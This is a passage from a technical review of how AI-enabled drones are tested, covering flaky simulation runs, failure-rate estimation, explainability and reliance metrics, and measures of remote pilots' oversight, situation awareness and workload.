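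The evidence is somewhat weaker than the 731 flights suggest, because they came from only 74 scenarios, each flown nine or ten times, and so are not independent. The same people judged safety and uncertainty from the same plots, which could have made the two look more closely linked than they are. The signal may also depend on the aircraft, since this drone has one forward-facing camera and must turn to look around. A drone with cameras on all sides might not show its uncertainty in its heading.

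Unsafe flights are much rarer in ordinary operations than in these tests, so false alarms would probably outnumber correct ones, as with alarms for unfamiliar images. False alarms might still be less common than in these tests, because the monitor rarely raised an alarm when the drone was far from obstacles.

### Scenarios that fail only sometimes

Khatiri and colleagues flew each scenario several times because the same settings do not always produce the same flight. Small differences in the timing of messages between programs, in rounding or in simulated sensor data can build up until the drone passes an obstacle on the other side.

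A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a scenario is safe. If a scenario fails in 10% of runs, the chance that it passes five runs in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At six minutes each, those runs take almost three hours. The competition's organisers used five runs per test in 2024, enough to find frequent failures but not to rule out occasional ones.

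Averaging the runs can hide a failure too. Shrinah and colleagues call a test critical if its average clearance over three runs is below 1.5 metres. If a drone crashes in one run and stays 2.5 metres from obstacles in the other two, the average is 1.7 metres, so the test would not count as critical. Testers should report the share of runs that fail and the smallest clearance as well as the average.

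Searches are especially prone to overstating how dangerous a scenario is, because they select the scenarios that turned out worst, sometimes by chance. The winning program in the 2025 competition submitted only tests in which the drone had already come within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in the full simulator. When the organisers repeated 57 of them, only 24 were critical on average, probably mainly because results vary between runs. Testers should therefore rerun selected scenarios and exclude the original runs when estimating the danger.

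Unstable outcomes also make faults harder to diagnose. Engineers often use delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing test one by one to find the smallest version that still fails. But if a shortened test passes, the engineer can't tell whether the removed part was needed to cause the failure or the failure just didn't occur that time.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to unstable tests. The basic version runs each shortened test many times and checks statistically whether it produces the same kind of failure. Two faster versions try cuts provisionally and repeat runs only when necessary. One also looks for stable moments in the simulation from which a shorter test can start.

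The study tested the methods on a lift control system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that added random variation. Shortening tests could also help with drones, although the study did not include any. If cutting a long mission down to one turn between two walls raised the failure rate from 10% to 50%, engineers would need five runs instead of 29 for at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The new rate would apply only to the shortened test, so engineers could use that test to find the cause but not to predict how often the full mission fails.

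### From a count of failures to a failure rate

The number of failures found depends on the search as well as the drone. In 2025, OptObstacles produced one critical test and PALM produced 40 for the same software. A developer who finds fewer failures after an update may therefore have a safer drone or a search that is less suited to the new version. A result of 58 critical tests out of 60 also does not mean that the drone gets too close to obstacles on 97% of its flights, because the program chose those tests for their danger.

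Importance sampling can recover a failure rate from tests that deliberately concentrate on dangerous conditions. Testers draw scenarios at random from a distribution that favours danger, then give each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in real operation / probability of the scenario in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the total number of test flights. For continuous quantities such as wind speed, probability densities replace probabilities.

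Suppose a drone flies through a gap and hits the right-hand wall if a gust from the left exceeds 12 metres per second. In real operation, sideways gusts follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second, so the drone crashes on about one flight in 32,000. Testers instead centre the simulated gusts on 12 metres per second, and about half of the flights crash. They then weight each crash by how likely its gust is in real operation relative to the simulation. A crash in a gust of 12 metres per second gets a weight of about 1/3,000, while one in a gust of 15 gets about 1/160,000. Adding up these weights and dividing by the total number of flights gives an estimate of the real crash rate. With 1,000 simulated flights, the estimate will typically be within about 7% of the true rate. Ordinary random simulation would need about 7 million flights for the same precision.

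The formula requires a known probability for every scenario in the test. In an adaptive search, these probabilities are usually unknown because each choice of scenario depends on earlier results. Testers can use the search to locate a dangerous region, then draw a new random sample around it and calculate the failure rate from that sample. If the sample contains few failures, they also need to determine statistically how far to trust the estimate.

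The sample must also include every important kind of failure. If gusts from the right can push the drone into the left-hand wall just as easily, the true failure rate is twice the rate from left gusts alone. A sample centred on strong gusts from the left would almost never include these failures, so the estimate would be half the true value, with no sign that anything was missing.

Errors in the real-world probabilities can matter even more. If the standard deviation of the gusts is 4 metres per second instead of 3, the drone hits the right-hand wall on about one flight in 740, or 43 times as often. Running more simulations with the wrong wind distribution would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

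## How is explainability measured?

Explainability needs different metrics for different users, because the same explanation can be useful to one person and useless to another. A remote pilot who sees "site clear" on the screen has a few seconds to accept or reject it. An engineer has weeks to find out whether the detector recognises people or only their shadows. After a crash, an investigator may have months but must work from whatever the drone recorded.

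| Person | When | Question | Suitable metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | In flight, within seconds | Is this output right? | Share of correct outputs accepted and wrong ones rejected in the time available |
| Engineer | During development | What does the network rely on? | Match between the explanation and the network's behaviour; share of deliberately planted faults found |
| Investigator | After an accident | What caused the failure? | Share of staged failures correctly diagnosed from the recordings |

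*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. A pilot needs a local explanation at the moment of decision, while engineers and investigators need both kinds.

EASA wants the drone's operator to be able to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. For airborne systems, its guidance proposes storing this data in crashworthy memory on board. Testers can check whether the data is sufficient by feeding the recording of a test flight back into the software and measuring how often it reproduces the original outputs.

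### Feature attribution and counterfactuals

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. SHAP, a widely used method, adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

Suppose a detector bases its probability of "occupied" on heat and movement. The probability is 0.1 with typical background values in place of both readings, 0.4 with only the real heat reading, 0.2 with only the real movement reading, and 0.9 with both. Heat adds 0.3 if its real reading is included first and 0.7 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 0.5. Movement adds 0.1 or 0.5, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

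Another method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal values to estimate which regions of an image raised the score. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) reports that researchers have applied both methods to drones that navigate with cameras, depth sensors or laser scanners. The study itself examines how a simulated drone uses optic flow, the apparent motion of its surroundings, and proposes hypotheses about how real bees navigate.

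A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "The detector would have reported 'clear' if the warm patch had been four degrees cooler." Algorithms usually look for the smallest such change. With images, that can be a change in brightness too slight for a person to see, like the counterexamples that solvers find when they check local robustness. Such a change would reveal a weakness in the detector but give a pilot no information about the garden below. A useful counterfactual therefore has to describe a change that is physically possible and large enough to notice.

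### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's output. The usual test is deletion, in which testers replace the features the explanation ranks highest and record how far the predicted probability drops. If those features mattered, the drop should be large.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, define a version of this test for software that detects cyberattacks on drones. They replace the top k features with values drawn from the training data and average the drop over k from 1 to 5:

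Δₖ = p(original input) − average p(input with its top k features replaced)

faithfulness = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + Δ₅) / 5

The paper gives the formula but not the resulting score. Even a published score would mean little without a comparison, because replacing any five features may lower the probability somewhat. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions from tables of data, therefore also removes features in random order. An invented example shows the calculation:

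| Features replaced | Drop, in the explanation's order | Drop, in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.22 |

For images, testers delete the highest-ranked pixels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) replaces them with the dataset's average colour in 100 steps and measures the area under the resulting probability curve. A smaller area means the probability fell sooner. An insertion test instead adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image.

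*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement for the removed pixels. A grey patch over a person on a concrete roof blends in, so the probability of "occupied" falls. On a lawn, the same patch may look like an object, and the probability may stay high even though the explanation picked the right pixels. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision software for vehicles, uses a metric called ROAD, which instead estimates the missing pixels from the rest of the image and adds some noise, so the edited images look more like those the network learned from.

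Deletion can also penalise a correct explanation. If two people are standing on the site and one is erased, the detector should still output "occupied" because the other remains. Testers can reduce this problem by also running the insertion test, in which either person alone should be enough to raise the probability of "occupied".

Some checks are too easy to be informative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a metric that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output, as 0.5 and 0.3 did in the heat and movement example. SHAP always passes because its method guarantees this.

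An explanation can score high on faithfulness even when the detector is flawed. If the detector recognises people only by their shadows, a faithful heat map highlights the shadows, so the engineer can see that the detector may fail under cloud. A heat map that outlined the people instead would look more convincing but would hide this fault.

### Stability and computing time

An explanation is stable if it barely changes when the input barely changes. Testers add noise too weak to alter the detector's answer and measure how much the heat map changes. If the highlighted area jumps from a person to a hedge between two nearly identical frames, a pilot can't use the map.

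Stability means little on its own, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. Testers can detect such a method by using it to explain both "occupied" and "clear" for the same image. If the two maps are nearly identical, the method is not explaining the answer.

The most faithful explanation method may be too slow or unstable for a pilot to use. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compared methods for explaining software that labels every pixel of an image. The method with the best deletion scores, which changes parts of the image and reruns the network, was the least stable of its kind. A method based on the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, was the fastest and most stable.

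Speed matters when an explanation is needed during flight. If a method hides 400 patches of an image one at a time, and the network takes 20 milliseconds to process each altered image, the explanation takes eight seconds. An investigator could easily wait that long, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 80 metres in that time.

### Can people predict what the drone will do?

A faithful explanation may still mean nothing to the person reading it. Testers can check understanding by pausing a recording of a flight, asking people what the drone will do next, and comparing the answers of those who received explanations with those of people who did not. The test needs varied situations, because if the drone flies straight on in 90% of them, someone who always answers "straight on" scores 90% without understanding the drone's behavior.

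In *Explaining autonomous drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) tested how well people could judge which of two simulated drones was better suited to a mission. Explanations given after each decision had only a small effect on how well participants learned to make this judgment by themselves. The researchers later concluded that explanations would be more useful before a decision, when people can still act on them.

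The amount of explanation matters too. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones explained their actions. When events happened simultaneously, 83% of the students could not understand or validate all of them. The researchers then changed the display to give a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. This reduces clutter, but it removes the details when a drone is wrong but its confidence is high. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it.

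### Appropriate reliance

Explanations are meant to help a pilot make better decisions. The simplest measure is decision accuracy, the share of the pilot's final decisions that are right. It doesn't show whether the pilot exercised any judgement, because a pilot who accepts every output from software that is right 95% of the time also scores 95%.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) proposed measuring it in two dimensions. Participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both dimensions, which in words are:

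relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to the AI's correct answer / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept their own correct answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a pilot wrongly judges 20 sites that the software gets right, and accepts the correction for 15 of them, giving an RAIR of 0.75. If the pilot also correctly judges 10 sites that the software gets wrong, but switches to the software's answer for six of them, the RSR is 0.4. Both scores are necessary, because a pilot who always accepted the software's answer would have an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

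*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on which measures to use. Its comparison also shows a gap in RSR. If a person first makes the same mistake as the AI and then notices it after reading the explanation, neither formula counts the decision, although this is how an explanation should help.

### The intrusion-alert experiment

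Nguyen and colleagues measured all of this in an experiment on drone security. They trained a classifier to detect cyberattacks from a drone's network traffic and flight data, then chose 20 alerts, 14 classified correctly and six incorrectly. Some of the incorrect classifications had high confidence and some of the correct ones had low confidence, so participants could not simply trust the high-confidence ones.

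The 57 participants formed three equal groups. The first saw only the classifier's predictions. The second had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals, charts of each feature's general effect, and a tool for changing feature values and seeing the result. The third could ask a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 for the same information in ordinary language. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
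|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Explanations improved accuracy, but a participant who accepted all the classifier's verdicts would have scored 0.70. The chat group scored barely above that, and the dashboard group only slightly above it. Much of the gain came from participants agreeing more often with a classifier that was usually right.

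Assuming participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that they accepted about 76% of correct verdicts without explanations and 93% with either interface. They accepted about 70% of wrong verdicts without explanations, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the chatbot. These rough estimates suggest that neither interface helped people catch more of the classifier's errors.

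The dashboard group accepted no more wrong verdicts than the group without explanations, but its RSR was half as high. This may be because some dashboard users accepted a wrong verdict at first and rejected it after looking at the data, and RSR doesn't count these cases.

The RSR figures are also noisy. Each participant saw only six wrong verdicts, and RSR includes only those the participant had first judged correctly. The fall from 0.57 to 0.11 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the dashboard's 0.29 and the chatbot's 0.11 could be. Nguyen and colleagues report significant differences across the three groups but no separate test comparing the two interfaces.

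All the participants had experience with AI or machine learning, so remote pilots without that experience might respond differently. They audited past incidents without time pressure, which is closer to an investigator's work than a pilot's. A pilot deciding whether to abandon a landing would have little chance to question a chatbot.

### Why trust ratings are a poor metric

Many studies ask users whether they trust an explanation or find it useful, which is easy to do. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot received higher average ratings than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and, very slightly, trust (4.23 against 4.20). A buyer who relied on these ratings would choose the chatbot, although its users made slightly less accurate decisions and gave up their own correct answers more often.

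Ratings predict some behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But following advice is only desirable when the advice is right, and the same study found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. Users who give low ratings may therefore be checking the advice more carefully than those who give high ratings.

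Other experiments suggest that explanations rarely help people spot errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no benefit from showing important features, similar examples or both.

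These results may not carry over to pilots. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. They also identified some methods that helped, including "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they accept advice. For example, a landing display could require the pilot to mark any people in the image before it shows the software's answer. Testers would have to check that the extra step left the pilot enough time to act.

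### Do explanations make a drone safer?

Philosophers including Alex London, Juan Durán, Karin Jongsma and Maya Krishnan argue that reliable behaviour matters more than explanation, according to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026). London points out that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can harm patients. Applied to drones, this view would favour an opaque detector that misses one occupied site in 10,000 over a transparent one that misses one in 1,000.

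According to Aerospace America's *Myths Busted*, a panel from NASA and industry similarly emphasised that regulations require crews to understand how a system behaves, but not necessarily how it works internally. For example, a pilot may need to know that the detector is unreliable over snow, but not which pixels cause its errors.

Buijsman replies that the AI's accuracy alone does not determine the outcome when a human makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without the AI, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

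These experiments do not show that explanations would have improved the decisions, and Nguyen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it. Buijsman accepts that current explanations often fall short, and recommends giving AI a role in which people can justify the final decision without referring to the AI's reasoning. A landing display could fill such a role by enlarging the part of the image that needs attention and leaving the pilot to judge what is there.

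An explanation can help a pilot take over from an autonomous system. McDermid and colleagues note that people need to understand a request to take control well enough to act on it effectively. A pilot who reads "camera image frozen, position reliable" knows to distrust the picture but not the map. The message describes the state of the system rather than a network's reasoning, so engineers can check that it is accurate by causing the fault. They can then compare how many pilots choose a safe action with and without the message.

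Explanations can help after a drone has lost its radio link and landed alone, even though no pilot could read them during the landing. Suppose the drone lands on someone at dusk. A measured miss rate of one in 1,000 implies that such accidents will sometimes happen, but it doesn't show whether this error was isolated or will recur whenever someone in a dark coat stands on wet paving.

Investigators can look for the cause of a failure by replaying the flight and changing one condition at a time until the failure disappears. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) develops an automated way to find such causes and tests it in two driving simulators. The method needs no access to the system's internals. This matters because outside investigators may be able to observe only inputs and outputs, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box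 Access* (2026) notes. That paper describes the methods for investigating AI incidents as immature relative to the stakes.

Testers can check a proposed cause of a failure by experiment. If investigators think a detector misses people because they are wearing dark coats on wet paving, testers can stage that scene repeatedly, vary the coat and the paving separately, and compare the miss rates. After developers retrain the detector, testers can repeat these scenes to see whether the fault is gone and rerun the original tests to see whether retraining made anything else worse.

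## How is effective human oversight measured?

Oversight of a drone works if the remote pilot notices that the AI is wrong, understands the problem, chooses the right action and takes it in time. Failures compound, so a pilot who succeeds 90% of the time at each of these four steps corrects only about 66% of the AI's errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding tasks. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires appropriate reliance on the AI, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. A good result on handovers doesn't establish that a person is good at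 error detection, because a pilot who responds well to a "GPS lost" alarm may still fail to spot a child on a site that the software has labelled "clear".

### Turning conditions into metrics

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose that action. They also need self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough, because that depends on the use. The tests below are examples for a pilot who supervises landings.

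| Condition | Possible test | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Pilots abort landings at different heights, with a delayed radio link | Share of commands that stop the descent in time |
| Epistemic access | Pilots see staged errors and say what is wrong | Share of errors they identify correctly in the time available |
| Self-control | Testers stage equally difficult errors early and late in a shift | Fall in the share of errors caught |
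| Fitting intentions | Testers give some pilots a target for deliveries per hour | Rise in the share of errors those pilots let through |

Causal power is the easiest to measure because it depends mostly on the equipment. Intentions are the hardest, partly because people tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. But testers can at least look for incentives that work against safety. For example, Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may accept outputs they would otherwise reject.

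A pilot can also have buttons to press but no real influence. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 people ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video a sound announced an emergency, and ten seconds later the participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. They always saw six actions, but a simulated AI left one, two, four or all six of them available. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, and in the last video every action led to a crash.

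Participants with only one available action chose faster and more accurately than those with two, four or six, and felt less responsible for the crash. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the other three groups. Participants could also reject every action, but across all groups they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. A buyer who looked only at decision accuracy would choose the one-action design, which gives the pilot almost no way to correct the AI. To find out whether pilots improve decisions, testers have to include cases in which the AI recommends the wrong action and a better one is available.

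### Catching errors without rejecting everything

As with landing-site detectors, a test of pilots has to count both missed errors and needless rejections. Signal detection theory combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. It uses two rates:

hit rate = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs

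false-alarm rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the pilot can tell wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A pilot with 80% hits and 10% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2.1. A pilot who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

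A separate number, the criterion c, shows how much evidence the pilot wants before rejecting an output:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

| Pilot | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.22 |

Pilots A and B are equally good at telling errors from correct outputs, but B rejects more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for separating sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c) because people can perform equally well overall with different decision strategies. The distinction also affects how an operator should address a low hit rate. A sharper camera image could raise d′, while an instruction to reject any doubtful site would mainly shift c.

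When errors are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the errors caught, as with alarms for unfamiliar images. Suppose one in 1,000 of the software's outputs is wrong. In a million outputs, pilot A stops 800 of the 1,000 errors and rejects 99,900 correct outputs, or about 125 for every error stopped. If each needless rejection sends the drone on a detour, pilot A reduces total harm only if a detour does less than about 1/125 of the harm of a missed error. Pilot B stops 100 more errors than pilot A but also rejects 99,900 more correct outputs.

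In a small test, a pilot's hit or false-alarm rate can easily be 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of hits or false alarms and one to the number of opportunities before calculating each rate. A pilot who catches all six staged errors and accepts all 14 correct outputs then gets a d′ of 3.3. With the same perfect record on a test ten times as long, the pilot would get 5.1. An authority should therefore not compare near-perfect scores from tests of different lengths.

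### Takeover time

Testers often measure handovers by takeover time, the delay before the pilot has control. The result depends on when they start timing. If a sensor fails 12 seconds before the alarm sounds and the pilot takes control five seconds after the alarm, the takeover time is five seconds from the alarm but 17 seconds from the fault, which is when the danger to people on the ground starts.

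An average takeover time can hide the slow responses that matter most. If nine pilots in ten take over in four seconds and the tenth needs 30, the average is 6.6 seconds. That would meet a ten-second limit on the average, even though one takeover in ten comes far too late. Pilots who never notice the fault have no takeover time, and if testers leave them out, the average can improve as more pilots miss the fault.

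A pilot can take over quickly but still fly badly. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite research on self-driving cars in which seat vibrations involved a trade-off between reaction time and steady steering. A drone pilot may likewise take control within two seconds but steer into a tree because the camera faces backwards. A more useful metric than takeover time is the share of all staged faults after which the drone reaches a safe state before a deadline. When the drone must avoid another aircraft, the deadline depends on how fast the two are approaching each other.

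### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening. Researchers usually divide it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. A pilot might perceive that the drone's battery is at 20%, understand that the headwind is draining it unusually fast, and predict that the drone won't reach its base.

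The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests this knowledge directly. Testers freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask questions whose answers the simulator has recorded. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used SAGAT to study pilots who inspected buildings with a fleet of simulated drones. Each answer's score was the number of correct items divided by the number of different items in the answer and the truth combined. If drones were working on buildings 1, 2 and 3 and a pilot named 1, 2 and 4, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. This score penalises wrong guesses as well as omissions. However, SAGAT covers only the moments and facts that testers choose, and after a few freezes pilots may start to memorise the kind of facts that come up.

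With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves after the task. The score is their rated understanding plus the attention they had available, minus the attention the situation demanded. This doesn't interrupt the task, but people can't report a hazard they never noticed. Wang and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which SAGAT measured what people knew, while SART was more closely related to their confidence.

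Self-reported ratings of awareness and workload need careful interpretation, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. Eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. They reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone. But threats could come from 14 positions around the drone and only eight around the car, so the difference may reflect the number of positions as well as the third dimension. Participants also rated their awareness higher when a vibrating vest signalled the hazards, even with the screens switched off. The vest covered every hazard in the task, but in service a pilot could feel fully informed while unaware of a hazard the vest had no signal for.

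The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. These ratings overlap with SART. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ratings by control room operators in which SART's items on attention grouped with the NASA-TLX items on mental demand, time demand and effort. A finding that awareness falls as workload rises may therefore arise partly because the two questionnaires measure some of the same things.

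NASA-TLX also does not directly measure performance. A low rating could come from a skilled pilot with an easy task or from one who has stopped paying attention. Because people give a single rating for the whole task, an hour with one minute of extreme workload may get much the same rating as an hour of steady, moderate work. Workload ratings can help explain why pilots miss errors, but a limit on workload can't replace a limit on missed errors.

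### One pilot, many drones

Delivery companies want each pilot to supervise many drones. Fan-out is an estimate of how many one person can handle:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is the average interval between the times a drone needs attention. Interaction time is how long the pilot needs each time, including the time to work out what is happening. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention every 140 seconds, the fan-out is seven.

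With seven drones, however, the pilot would be busy every second and could keep up only if the requests came at perfectly even intervals. Real requests bunch together and form a queue. The table gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 20 seconds.

| Drones | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait before the pilot starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 4 seconds |
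| 4 | 57% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 71% | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 86% | 60 seconds |
| 7 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If a drone can safely wait only 15 seconds on average, the practical limit is four drones per pilot. Simultaneous emergencies lower it further. Suppose satellite signals fail across a district and five drones need help at once. The last one waits 80 seconds, and if each problem must be solved within 30 seconds, the pilot can solve only one of the five in time. The random-arrival calculation misses such cases because it assumes that drones' problems are independent.

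Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out for their building inspections using the time pilots spent on three kinds of task. Pilots needed about 5 seconds to launch a recharged drone, 38 to fly one by hand after a warning or a lost GPS signal, and 51 to plan a new route. The average, weighted by how often each task arose, was 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6.

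Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. Awareness scores run from 0 to 1, and workload scores from 1 to 10.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

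Ten drones are just within the calculated fan-out of 10.6, and each drone did nearly as much work as in a fleet of five. But the pilots knew much less about which drones were in trouble and why, a problem that measuring output alone would have missed. The drop in output at 15 drones is harder to interpret because the task had only 532 inspection points, so even a perfect pilot could not have averaged more than 35.5 per drone without repeating some. All these figures are rough because there were only six pilots, and Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound because delays and poor video would make real interventions slower.

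Fleet sizes change during a shift. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect people who monitor a swarm. In two online studies, 34 members of the public watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload.

Workload tended to stay higher after a small reduction in the number of drones than when the number had not changed, and lower after a small increase. Small changes barely affected accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more between clips. The effects on workload faded with these larger jumps. Hunt and colleagues attribute this to a mental reset, although they had predicted that larger jumps would make workload deviate more.

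A rating at 12 drones depends partly on whether the pilot had 10 or 14 a moment earlier, which a test at a constant fleet size would miss. The studies are weaker evidence of how many drones a pilot can supervise, because software could often flag a missing drone automatically, as Hunt and colleagues point out.

### Trials with delivery pilots

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of the few trials with trained delivery pilots. It analyses six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, who each supervised two simulated one-hour shifts. One shift had about 30 drones in the air, and the other averaged 62 or 90, depending on the week. During each shift, the pilots had to handle approaching crewed aircraft and a change to bad weather.

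These numbers are far above the fan-out of 10.6 because Wing's drones fly their routes and handle most problems without help. In the trial, the pilots mainly decided whether to pause further departures, so adding drones created little extra work. Workload estimates from body sensors generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly with the number of drones, although a computer model had predicted overload in both shifts.

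The pilots also answered over 92% of the situation-awareness questions correctly, but two of the three questions were easy to get right by default. They asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or expected its operability to change within the next few minutes. The correct answer to both was "no" throughout five of the six parts of the shift, so someone who always said "no" would have scored at least 83% on them.

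The bad weather was the most meaningful test, because "no" counted as correct only after pilots had noticed the weather and paused departures. In the shifts with about 30 drones, four of the six pilots failed the question asked two minutes after the weather report changed, and three of those four also failed the next one, more than five minutes after the change. The pilots got only five of these 12 answers right, compared with an overall score of 93% for the same shifts. The report attributes the errors mainly to pilots not noticing the change. The improvised weather display, a slide with a line of coded text that replaced the pilots' usual tools, may have contributed.

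Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that they "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. All six pilots supervised the larger fleet second, after practising with the smaller one, and the researchers attribute the better answers in the second shift to learning. A study of six people could also miss a moderate effect. The trial is better evidence that pilots of highly automated drones can have a normal workload and still overlook a change that requires action.

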